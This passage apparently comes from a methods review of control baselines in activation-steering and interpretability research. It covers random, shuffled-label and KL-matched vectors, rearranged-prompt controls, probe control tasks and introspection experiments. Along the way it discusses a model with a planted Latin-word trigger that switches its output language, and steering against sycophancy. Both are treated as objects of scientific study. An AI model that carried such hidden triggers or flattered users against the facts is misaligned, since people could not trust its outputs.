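Matching on entropy controls for flattening more directly. Researchers adjust the strength of a random vector until it changes the average entropy by as much as the tested vector does. They can also leave the activations unchanged and divide the logits by a constant that produces the same entropy, which isolates the effect of flattening. The control matters most when the outcome is the probability of a large set of tokens. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026), for example, steer a Llama model towards Hindi and measure the total probability of Hindi tokens minus that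 of English tokens over the first three steps. If English tokens start with nearly all the probability, flattening alone narrows the gap.

Two perturbations can produce the same entropy but differ in KL divergence from the original distribution. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an intervention swaps them, the entropy stays the same while the KL divergence is 1.76 nats. A baseline matched on entropy can therefore change the output distribution much less than the intervention does, so it is safer to run both an entropy-matched and a KL-matched baseline.

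### Baselines built from the model's own activations

Another weakness of random directions is that they are nearly perpendicular to the tested vector and mostly point where the model's activations rarely vary. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.014 for the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen3-14B. Luo and colleagues added two baselines that stay closer to the model's normal activity.

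The first consists of random combinations of the main axes of variation in the activations, found by principal component analysis (PCA). Luo and colleagues used the top eight axes. If the tested vector works only because it lies where activations vary most, these combinations should work as well.

A second baseline uses shuffled labels. Contrastive activation addition builds a steering vector by averaging the differences in activation between paired examples with and without a behaviour. For the baseline, researchers flip a coin for each pair to decide which activation to subtract, then average as before. This keeps the examples and procedure the same but should remove the consistent link to the behaviour. If the shuffled vectors have an equally strong effect, that would suggest the original vector's effect came from the examples or the procedure.

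### What happened in SteerCheck

Luo and colleagues applied these baselines to a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, or less likely to agree with a user who is wrong. At layer 28, the vector raised the logit difference in favour of the intended answer by an average of 4.23 over 128 questions. They compared it with 320 directions from each of three families, all matched on off-target KL. To pass, the vector's average effect had to beat each family at a corrected p-value below 0.01.

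| Baseline | Draws that beat the tested vector | Corrected p | Result for the average effect | Standard deviation of cosine with the tested vector | Share with cosine of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | passed | 0.014 | 0% |
| Main activation subspace | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | passed | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | failed | 0.577 | 25.3% |

With random directions as the only control, the result would have looked like a clear success. The vector narrowly failed against vectors made from shuffled labels, but their cosines with it are a reason to doubt that this counts against it. A quarter of the shuffled vectors were still substantially aligned with the tested one, and the four that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93, so they were close copies of the vector they were meant to be controls for. Shuffled vectors that were more aligned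 with the tested vector also tended to have larger effects, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

It is easiest to see how this happens in an extreme case. If every pair had the same difference d, any shuffled average would be some multiple of d, and after rescaling it would be either d or −d. In general, Luo and colleagues show that the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly

A = (root mean square of dᵢ · u) / (root mean square of |dᵢ|)

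where dᵢ is the difference for pair i and u is the direction of the average difference. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more examples does not solve the problem. A was 0.61 here, and across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer the simulated standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92. These all came from two related series of Qwen models. The overlap does not make the p-value wrong, provided the two signs in each pair really are interchangeable when there is no effect. It limits what the test can distinguish.

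The random baseline was too easy to beat, and the shuffled baseline retained much of the effect it was meant to exclude. Random directions produced 26.5% of the tested vector's effect on average, but directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 with that vector produced 73%. Beating random directions therefore doesn't show that the tested vector is special, since many other directions would beat them too. General disruption doesn't fully explain the effect either, because reversing the vector at the same dose changed the logit difference by −3.90.

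Luo and colleagues had also required the intervention to beat every family on a second statistic, the seventh-smallest effect among the 128 questions. It beat none of the three, so the complete test was negative. Because they did not know how large an effect had to be for that statistic to detect it, the result does not establish specificity, but it is not evidence against it either.

### Showing that the test can be passed

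A negative result is hard to interpret if no intervention could have passed the test. Luo and colleagues ran positive controls on two vectors, using 512 questions and 999 draws per family. One vector, which they expected to have a strong effect, made the model continue English text in French, and the other made text less toxic.

| Model | English to French | Less toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | passed | did not pass |
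| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | passed | passed |

The complete test can therefore be passed, at least with more data, but none of the three passes held in a sensitivity check that allowed for slight departures from the assumption behind the shuffling. These runs also used a different shuffle, with exactly eight positive and eight negative signs in every block of 16 pairs. Balancing the signs cancels whatever is identical in all the pairs, so it should leave less of the tested direction behind, though the alignment figures from the first experiment don't apply to this shuffle.

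They also planted directions with a known alignment to the behaviour's gradient. A planted direction needed an alignment between 0.05 and 0.07 to beat every random draw in the main experiment, and the sycophancy vector's alignment was 0.15. A planted series like this shows how small an effect the comparison could have detected.

Even if the vector had beaten every size-matched baseline, that would not have shown that it made the model more truthful. Luo and colleagues tested it on prompts where the user was wrong and on matching prompts where the user was right, using two models and two scoring methods. The score for correcting a wrong user rose in all four cases, but the score when the user was right fell in three of them. This suggests that the vector made the model contradict users whether they were right or wrong. When people rated the models' text, DeepSeek corrected wrong users more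 often without a clear loss elsewhere, while Qwen showed no clear improvement.

### An effect that survived three baselines

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested contrastive activation addition more widely, on seven behaviours in four models. Raj chose the strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three standard benchmarks within a set limit, and fixed it before running any controls. This procedure gave 109 different interventions. On new questions, they moved the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average.

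Raj compared each intervention with 20 random vectors of equal length, 20 vectors from shuffled labels and 20 random vectors matched on off-target KL. Raj measured off-target KL on 48 prompts about the other six behaviours and accepted a match within 10%, which 94.7% of attempts achieved. All three baselines had average effects close to zero.

That is stronger evidence than a single vector in a single model, but the near-zero average is not very informative about shuffled labels. Shuffling produces vectors that point with the tested one about as often as against it, so their effects cancel in the average even if individual vectors are close copies. The spread is more informative, and Raj counted how often the tested vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its baseline. Summed over the four models, it did so in 105 of 109 interventions against vectors of equal length, 92 against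 vectors with matched KL and 79 against vectors from shuffled labels. In Llama 3.1 the last figure was only 17 of 32. This fits the overlap that Luo and colleagues measured, although Raj did not report cosines for the shuffled vectors. With 20 draws the percentile is a rough threshold, and Raj treats it as descriptive.

The benchmarks missed some side effects. At the 3-point limit, steering raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6% on average and lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 10.2 points. A baseline matched to the intervention on one set of unrelated prompts may likewise differ from it on another.

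### Equal doses across models

Comparisons between models are harder because a vector of the same length can be a large perturbation in one model and a small one in another. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) audited 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. One experiment added a vector for a concept such as Paris and measured whether words related to Paris became more likely. When the experiment used unscaled vectors at a fixed layer and strength, and measured the probability of the target's first token, the effect grew steadily with size in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, so it looked like an ability that emerges in larger models.

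The size of the push had varied as well. The unscaled vector was between 12% and 27% as long as the residual stream, with no regular relation to model size. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment under four rules:

1. Choose layers, strengths and directions on one set of concepts and test them on another.
2. Set the length of the added vector as a fraction of the residual stream's length.
3. Require the vector to raise the target relative to a control concept, the control concept's own vector to do the reverse, and random vectors to do neither.
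4. Compare the scores with those from shuffled labels or made-up concepts, and report confidence intervals.

Steering still worked at every model size, but the trend with size was no longer significant. The slope was 0.31 per doubling (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.73). A moderate increase remains possible, and Wu and colleagues estimate that ruling one out would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

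The choice of layer and strength, or operating point, could also create a false pattern by itself. At one hand-picked point, the share of concepts that passed jumped between 25% and 88% from one model size to the next. When Wu and colleagues chose the point using separate concepts, the share stayed between 71% and 100%. The apparent growth in the original trend required unscaled vectors, the first-token measure and a fixed operating point together. When the target was measured against a control concept, unscaled vectors at a fixed layer and strength showed no significant growth (slope 0.22, interval −0.02 to 0.62).

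Scaling by the residual stream makes lengths comparable, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee an equal effect on the output. To equalise the effect, researchers would have to calibrate the strength separately in each model, for instance by matching off-target KL on the same prompts.

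## Building a prompt with the same tokens and no structure

Size-matched controls change the intervention but keep the prompt the same. An intervention could outperform all of them and still raise the logit for "lamp" whether or not "lamp" followed "vase" earlier in the text. The no-structure same-token control tests for this by keeping the intervention the same and changing the prompt.

### The procedure

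1. State the relation precisely enough for a program to check it. For the look-up heads, the relation is that the target comes immediately after the earlier occurrence of the final word.
2. Keep the tokens, the number of times each one occurs, the length of the prompt, the final token and the target's distance from the end.
3. Rearrange the rest so that the relation no longer holds.
4. Run the model on both prompts without the intervention, and confirm that its predictions reflect the relation in one and not in the other.
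5. Apply the same intervention to both prompts, at the same layer, token position and strength.
6. Subtract the lift in the rearranged prompt from the lift in the original.

The second step matters because a model may give higher logits to words that are recent or frequent in the prompt, and an intervention may strengthen that effect. With the length fixed, the intervention also acts at the same position in both prompts.

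### Rearranging the word pair

In "vase lamp river coin vase", the first four words can come in 24 orders. The table shows four of them.

| Prompt | Place of "lamp" | Word after the first "vase" | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| vase lamp river coin vase | 2nd | lamp | structured prompt |
| coin lamp vase river vase | 2nd | river | good control, "lamp" stays in place |
| lamp vase river coin vase | 1st | river | good control, "coin" stays in place |
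| river coin vase lamp vase | 4th | lamp | no control, the pair is intact |

"Coin lamp vase river vase" meets every condition in the procedure, but it moves "coin", the wrong target, from fourth place to first. The only order that breaks the pair and keeps both "lamp" and "coin" in place is "river lamp vase coin vase". In that prompt, the heads should retrieve "coin", so "coin" could not serve as the wrong target. Swapping the first two words of the original keeps "coin" in place but moves "lamp" one place further from the end. This version and the first are both quick to run, and if the lift disappears in both, the new position of "lamp" or "coin" is unlikely to be the reason.

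In the last row, every word except the final one has moved, yet "lamp" still follows "vase". A random shuffle of n words keeps a given pair intact with probability 1/n, which is one in four here. Suppose that doubling the heads' output lifts "lamp" by 1.4 when the pair is intact and by 0.1 when it is not. The average over all 24 orders is then about 0.43, and a reader could wrongly conclude that 30% of the effect does not need the pairing. A program should check every shuffle and discard those that keep the pair.

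In a good control prompt, doubling the heads' output should also raise the logit of "river", the word that now follows "vase". This rise is a useful positive control because it shows that the heads still retrieve words in the rearranged prompt. If the logit of "lamp" doesn't change, researchers can then rule out head failure as the reason.

### Checking that the relation has gone

A shuffle can also fail because researchers are wrong about which relation the model uses. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied a model whose developers had planted a trigger during training. Three Latin words, nine tokens in all, switch its output from English to French. Reordering the three words would be a poor control, because four of the five new orders still switched the language about 96% of the time, compared with 98.9%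 for the original order. The fifth, complete reversal, lowered the rate to 69.8%.

Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries broke the trigger. Only 12% of prompts favoured French, compared with 98% when the trigger was intact. The median gap between French and English logits fell from +5.5 to −0.5, close to the −0.7 of prompts with no trigger. The trigger evidently depends on the order of tokens within each word but hardly on the order of the words. A control that shuffled only the words would have left the mechanism running, and its effects would have looked unspecific.

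A shuffle that keeps the relation can be useful when researchers choose it deliberately. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026), which examines how models track which items in a text belong together, tested steering on contexts with some statements reordered or removed but the underlying links unchanged. Steering still lowered the logit of the original answer and raised that of the intended one. An effect that depends on the relation should survive this kind of shuffle and disappear when the links change.

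### Reassigned answers in few-shot prompts

A few-shot prompt contains worked examples followed by a new question. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used prompts with ten examples of a task such as translating English into Spanish. For the control, they reassigned the answers among the examples, so that "dog → perro" and "cat → gato" might become "dog → gato" and "cat → perro". The inputs, the answers, the final question and its position all stayed the same.

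The reassignment had a large effect on behaviour. Shih and colleagues replaced the activations at the shuffled prompt's final token with those from the correct prompt, from a chosen layer through to the last. The patched run therefore produced the correct prompt's logits, so the gain from patching equals the difference between the two prompts. The log-probability of the right answer minus that of an alternative rose by 2.64 nats for translation in a Llama model and by 4.41 nats for putting verbs into the past tense in a Qwen model.

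Every answer in the shuffled translation prompt is still a Spanish word, so the model can still infer that it should reply in Spanish. A difference in lift between the two prompts would therefore be evidence about how the model matches words to their translations, but not about how it chooses the language.

### Walks on a grid and a ring

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a network shaped like a grid or a ring. They gave Llama-3.1-8B long lists in which consecutive words were neighbours on the network. With enough context, the model became good at naming a neighbour of the last word. The rise in accuracy didn't fit simple memorisation, but the memorisation baseline only checked whether a word had appeared before. The model could still have been copying transitions it had seen, as induction heads do.

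In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tested this alternative. They paired 1,400-token prompts, one from a 16-word grid and one from a 16-word ring, that ended in the same word. Their score was the average logit of that word's neighbours on the grid minus the average logit of its neighbours on the ring. Patching the final position's activation from the grid prompt into the ring prompt recovered 60% of the difference in score between the two prompts at layer 16 and 99% at layer 30.

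To check whether the patch only strengthened transitions already in the ring prompt, they looked separately at held-out edges, the grid links missing from that prompt. The contrast for these edges was −2.8 at layer 16, +0.5 at layer 26 and +2.0 at layer 30. Late patches therefore raise neighbours that the ring prompt never linked to the final word. This is weaker evidence that the model had inferred the grid, because the patched activation came from a prompt that probably covered nearly all of the grid's 24 links. Layer 30 is also close to the end of the model, so the patch may have carried over a finished answer.

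Steering had a more modest effect. Kowalyshyn and colleagues subtracted the average activation for ring contexts from the average for grid contexts, and added the result to new ring prompts. At the highest strength, this recovered 45% of the difference in score, compared with 2% for a random vector of the same length and −0.6% for a vector made with shuffled graph labels. They describe matching the length only for the random vector. Averaging over 1,000 contexts per graph with shuffled labels should leave a very short vector, which may explain its small effect. The logits for held-out edges were also much harder to steer, so the model may be copying transitions from the context.

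The grid and ring prompts use the same words, but probably with different frequencies. A word in the middle of the grid has four neighbours and a corner word has two, so a long random walk visits the middle word twice as often. On a ring, all words appear about equally often. Choosing walks in which each word appears the same number of times in both prompts would rule out word frequency as an explanation.

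### Sentence structure or word position

Sentences allow a neater construction because the same words can often form two grammatical sentences. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) use this to test edits to GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. They approximate its activations as a sum of terms that each combine a word with a role, such as "adjective describing the object". To move an adjective, they subtract the term for its old role and add the term for its new one. The edit succeeds if the model responds as though the adjective had been in the new place all along.

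Such an edit might only change the word's position in the sequence, so McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of sentences like these:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

Both sentences contain the same nine words, and in both the edit moves "popular" from fifth place to eighth, where it describes the librarian. But the librarian is the object of the verb in one sentence and part of a phrase about the tutor in the other. If the edits only changed position, the edit made for each sentence should also work on the other.

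For sentences with prepositional phrases like "behind the tutor", edits worked at least 94% of the time on the sentences they were made for and at most 7% of the time on their partners. The results for relative clauses, such as "who the professor stops", were less clear. Matched edits worked at least 98% of the time, but four of the eight mismatched combinations also worked 38% to 61% of the time. Position alone therefore cannot explain the results, though it may still contribute, especially in relative clauses.

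### Changing the position instead of the prompt

Researchers can also keep the prompt unchanged and apply the intervention at a token where the relation is absent. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) did this in *Copying Before Suppression*, using the same name task as Zhang and Nanda, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They balanced the order of the names so a name's position did not reveal the answer.

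Early in training, the small model Pythia-160M assigns a higher logit to the repeated name. The logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" averaged −0.753. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the activation at the second "John" with one from a sentence that had "Alice" there, which raised the difference by 0.953. A random vector of the same length raised it by 0.920, so nearly all of the change came from disrupting the old activation rather than from supplying a new name.

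The effect of disruption depended heavily on position. The same random replacement changed the difference by +2.152 at the first "John", by −3.536 at "Mary" and by −0.815 at the word after the first "John". By the end of training, random replacement at the second "John" lowered the difference by 4.126, while the sign did not change at the other three positions. These controls support the claim that the second mention's role reversed during training, but Dahiya and Blondin note that replacing the whole activation can't show which of its features is responsible.

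### Control tasks for probes

The idea of keeping the inputs and breaking only the relation goes back to research on probes, which are classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. A probe can be accurate because the activations encode the property or because the probe has learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to tell these apart. For parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. The sentences and the set of 45 tags stayed the same, and each tag was about as common as before, but the tags were now unrelated to grammar, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's tag.

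Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer learns arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

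Activations can contain information that helps a probe predict even random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper suggested the probe was the best. The activations still encode which word is present, and a probe can use that to predict the word's random tag. A rearranged prompt has the same weakness, since it may keep some relation the researchers did not think of.

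One solution is to use separate controls that each break a different relation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

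### What the mechanism reads and what it writes

The look-up heads read which word followed the earlier "vase", then write a vector that raises that word's logit. The same-token control tests whether an intervention's effect depends on the reading step. An intervention that writes the vector for "lamp" directly should raise the logit of "lamp" in any prompt, even if the hypothesised mechanism is real and normally ends by writing that same vector.

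This makes "apply the same intervention" ambiguous. Researchers could double whatever the heads produce in each prompt, or they could save the heads' output from the structured prompt and add that vector in both prompts. The two methods are identical in the structured prompt. In the rearranged prompt, doubling should raise the logit for "river", because the heads read "river" there. Adding the saved vector should instead raise the logit for "lamp", because the vector holds the result of the look-up in the structured prompt.

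The table shows what to expect if the look-up account is correct.

| Intervention | "Lamp" in the structured prompt | "Lamp" in the rearranged prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Double the heads' current output | rises | stays flat |
| Add the output saved from the structured prompt | rises | rises |
| Add the unembedding vector of "lamp" | rises | rises |
| Erase the information about the preceding word at "lamp" | falls | stays flat |

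The look-up account predicts equal lifts from the two interventions that write "lamp" directly, so equal lifts there are not evidence against it, but they don't support it either. Steering vectors in few-shot experiments can work the same way. When Shih and colleagues added one to shuffled prompts, it recovered 54% of the gap to the correct prompt in Qwen and 82% in Llama, even though the shuffled prompts contained no correctly paired examples.

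Researchers can test a claim about writing by keeping what they wrote and changing the computation that should use it. Shih and colleagues trained a Qwen model to report a running state as it worked through a list of moves. One part of the state, a hidden bit, depended on both which moves occurred and their order. The researchers flipped this bit in the activations without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model then applied the next move to the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

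Changing the next move changed the prediction to match, which would not happen if the edit had written an answer directly. Shih and colleagues also inserted an activation from a run in which the same state had led to a different result. In the version with the weaker effect, the model's prediction matched the current move 80% of the time and the result from the other run 20%. This is good evidence that later layers read the edited value as a state, at least in a model trained to write its states down.

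The opposite approach is to change only what the mechanism reads. Dahiya and Blondin had identified heads that promote the repeated name early in training. They replaced the information those heads copy from the first "John" with the corresponding information for a different name, and left the prompt's other activations alone. In all four models they tested, the heads' contribution shifted towards the new name. This is evidence about copying that replacing the whole activation at the second "John" could not provide.

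### Different starting points and ceilings

Breaking the relation usually lowers the target's score before any intervention, which can by itself make the measured effect differ between the two prompts. Suppose "lamp" has a probability of 0.60 in the structured prompt and 0.02 in the rearranged one, and an intervention adds 1.4 to its logit in both, leaving other logits unchanged. The probability rises by 0.26 in the structured prompt and by 0.06 in the rearranged one, so the effect seems to depend on the pairing although it doesn't. If "lamp" starts at 0.98 in the structured prompt, the same intervention adds only 0.015, and the effect seems stronger without the pairing. Measuring the change in logits removes both errors if researchers also correct for changes in the scale of the logits.

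Accuracy is even less informative. GPT-2 Small chose the right word in 99.5% of Huang's copying examples, but the average log-probability was −0.83, equivalent to a probability of about 0.44. An intervention could change that probability a lot without changing the model's top answer.

Measuring logits doesn't help if the mechanism itself has reached a ceiling. If the heads already attend almost entirely to "lamp", an intervention that sharpens their attention can have little effect. Longer lists or several similar pairs can make the look-up harder and leave room for improvement. Researchers can also weaken the mechanism instead, and check whether the logit for "lamp" falls only in the structured prompt.

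### Scrambled text that disrupts the model

Shuffling a sentence may turn it into gibberish, though shuffling a list of nouns makes it no stranger. The lift could then vanish because the gibberish makes the model work badly in general. Kulumba and colleagues found a similar problem when they replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise. In 6 of 10 test cases, the model produced degenerate text, such as repeated characters and HTML tags.

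Kulumba and colleagues repeated their main measurements with common English words in place of the noise, which kept the model's behaviour coherent. From layer 7 onward, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points. At layer 3, restoring the final position's activation recovered 47% of the trigger's effect with common words but only 1% with noise. They attribute this difference to the heads in the next few layers, which received meaningless input from the noisy positions and could not assemble the trigger.

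The best remedy is to swap parts of the same type so that both prompts remain grammatical, as in the sentences about the dancer and the tutor. Where this is impossible, researchers can compare the entropy of the model's predictions in the two prompts and prefer scrambles that keep it similar. They can also test an unrelated ability in both prompts, such as repeating a word or continuing a simple count. If the model loses this ability after the scrambled text, a missing lift is weak evidence about the relation.

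## Control questions in experiments on whether models detect injected concepts

In concept injection experiments, researchers add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a language model's activations and ask the model whether it notices an injected thought. The vector often makes "yes" more likely. To test whether this happens because the model has detected the injection, researchers can keep the injection and the answer token the same and change the question. If detection is the cause, the same vector should not make "yes" more likely when the question is whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The debate about whether language models can detect changes to their own activations depends heavily on this control.

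### The original experiment

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made a vector for each of 50 words. He recorded a model's activations on a request to talk about the word, then subtracted the average for other words. The prompt told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it. A trial counted as a success only if the model answered coherently, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never reported one.

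Runs without an injection are essential because some models claim to detect one regardless. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed detection in about 40% of trials, with or without an injection. But these runs can't show why an injection makes "yes" more likely. The vector might push towards "yes" in general, or make the model less sure of "no".

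Lindsey tested whether injection makes the model more likely to say "yes" in general by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answered with "no". The model did not answer "yes" more often. Its answers became incoherent at high injection strengths, but not at the strength used in the main experiment.

### A changed logit behind an unchanged answer

Lindsey's control counted answers, which change only when "yes" overtakes "no", so it could miss smaller shifts towards "yes". *Introspection or confusion?*, an early replication on small open models, added a vector for text in capital letters to a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model and compared the detection question with "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" As the strength increased, the logit of "yes" minus that of "no" rose towards zero for both questions. At a moderate strength, the difference had crossed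 zero only for the detection question, so the model answered "yes" to that question and "no" to the other. Counting answers would therefore have made the effect look specific to the detection question.

Researchers still use easy factual questions as controls. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested models that read images as well as text. In one model, injections changed no correct "no" answers to "yes" on 100 unrelated questions. In other models, the share of "yes" answers was at most 8% with injections, against 5% to 10% without an injection or with random directions. This rules out a push towards "yes" strong enough to overturn a confident "no", but a weaker push could still change an answer the model was less sure of.

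### The same shift on both questions

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) injected ten concept vectors into the tokens of a sentence in Llama 3.1 8B, at eight layers and five strengths, and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought in the sentence. Their score was the logit of "YES" minus that of "NO", relative to the same prompt without an injection. For the control, they kept the injection and asked factual questions whose answer was "no".

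At layer 0 and the highest strength, the injection raised the score by 3.19 logits on the detection question and 3.22 on the controls. Detection accuracy at this setting was 97.3% after adjustment for the model's preference for "NO", which would have looked impressive without the controls. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.01. The unadjusted score was −3.96 before injection, so even the largest shift left the model favouring "NO" on average.

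The control shift averaged +1.66 at layer 0 but between −0.32 and −0.41 from layer 12 onwards. Later injections therefore made "NO" slightly more likely on both questions, so "yes-bias" is not quite the right name for this effect. The shift depended on the injection layer and hardly at all on the question's content.

Hahami and colleagues also designed tasks that a model cannot solve through a bias towards answering "yes". In one, they injected a vector into one of ten sentences and asked the model for the sentence's number. Accuracy reached 88%, compared with 10% for guessing. In another, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. They swapped the strengths between the sentences to cancel any preference for one position. Accuracy reached 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both abilities disappeared when the injection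 came after roughly the first ten layers.

These results are good evidence that information about the location of an early injection reaches the answer, but weaker evidence that the model recognises it as an injection. In a version with five sentences, every attention head in the layer just after the injection increased its attention most towards the injected sentence. A model whose attention is drawn to one sentence might answer any "which sentence?" question with that sentence's number. A suitable control would keep the injection and ask which sentence mentions a violin when none does.

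### One correlation, two conclusions

In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) trained small models to locate injections, which raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama from 9.6% to 60.6%. They also revisit the yes-or-no control, but in the main text and the appendix they draw opposite conclusions from the same figures.

| | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
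| Layers | eight, from 0 to 30 | 3, 6 and 9 |
| Strengths | 1 to 5 | 5, 10, 50 and 250 |
| Correlation between detection and control | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Meaning given to −0.006 ± 0.033 | detection shift minus control shift | control score alone |
| Conclusion | a general shift explains the "yes" answers | the "yes" answers show real sensitivity |

The correlation means that the control score predicts the detection score almost perfectly from one setting to the next, as a shared cause would produce, so it cannot support the appendix's conclusion. It isn't enough to prove the main text right either, because a correlation doesn't measure the relative size of the shifts. Detection shifts of 10, 20 and 30 logits would correlate perfectly with control shifts of 1, 2 and 3, even though the detection shifts are ten times as large.

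The conclusion therefore depends on what −0.006 measures. In the main text, it is the average difference between the two shifts, and all the points lie on the line where the shifts are equal. On that reading, a general shift accounts for the whole effect. The appendix defines its score as the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", without subtracting a baseline. By that definition, an average control score of −0.006 would mean that the model was evenly split on whether 1+1=3, a sign of severe disruption. If the figure is instead the change in the control score, an average so close to zero at strengths up to 250 is hard to believe, because a strength of 5 at layer 0 of the same model had already moved the controls by 3.22 logits.

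The main text's figures also match those in *Detecting the Disturbance* after rounding, and come from the same 40 combinations of layer and strength. The number in the appendix is most likely correct but labelled as the wrong quantity. The numbers support the main text, so the 8-billion-parameter Llama's yes-or-no answers are not evidence of detection.

### Easy, ambiguous and confusing questions

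In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) used control questions with different degrees of certainty. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only during the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the steering vector and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. Because they wrote the first exchange in advance, the text was identical with and without the injection. With no further information in the prompt, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to only 0.3%. When the prompt included a document explaining how models could have access to their earlier activations, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

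On easy control questions, where "yes" or "no" is clearly correct, the model's answers shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. On ambiguous questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, they shifted by at most 8.0 points. Confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, have a definite answer that the model often gets wrong, and on these the shift reached 25.8 points. The largest shift on the detection question was 39.1 points, but with some of the other documents, answers to the confusing questions shifted more than answers to the detection question.

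The result for easy questions is less reassuring than it looks, because their probabilities start so close to 0 or 1. A shift of 4.4 in the gap between the two logits would raise "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Output flattening could cause the same rise by shrinking the gap to 8.5% of its original size. The table shows how many percentage points each effect would move the probabilities for the other kinds of question. The starting values for the easy questions are illustrative.

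| Question | "Yes" before injection | Change if "yes" gains 4.4 logits | Change if the gap shrinks to 8.5% | Largest observed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, answer "no" | 0.001% | +0.1 | +27 | below 0.2 |
| Detection | 0.8% | +39 | +39 | +39.1 |
| Ambiguous | 50% | +49 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Easy, answer "yes" | 99.999% | 0 | −27 | below 0.2 |

The easy questions are strong evidence against flattening on this scale, but their answers would look the same under a large general push towards "yes". The ambiguous questions are evidence against that push, provided that each question, and not just their average, started near 50%. So neither flattening nor a general push can explain the result alone.

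The confusing questions also leave open the possibility that the injection mainly disturbs answers the model gives with low confidence. This category is hard to interpret because it has only four questions, and one of them asks whether the model remembers earlier conversations. The shift in this category could therefore reflect low confidence, the inclusion of a question about the model itself, or both.

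Random vectors moved "yes" by an average of 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors of the same length. However, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that vectors of equal length do not necessarily do equal damage.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also asked the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, reshuffled between trials. With the explanatory document, an intermediate layer's predictions were right 99.7% of the time for "programming" but only 0.4% for "cats". A push towards "yes" would not lead the model to the right number, but traces of the concept left in the earlier activations could, even if the model did not recognise that anyone had put them there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

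In a further experiment, the control questions prevented a false positive. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected a vector derived from a model made misaligned by fine-tuning. The injection shifted answers to the ambiguous control questions by 16.6 points on average and answers to the detection question by only 2.0, so they did not count the result as detection.

### Questions close to the topic

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, by injecting vectors for 821 concepts. When the vectors were injected at layer 30, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Without an injection, Qwen never claimed to detect one in 30 runs, and Llama never did in 50.

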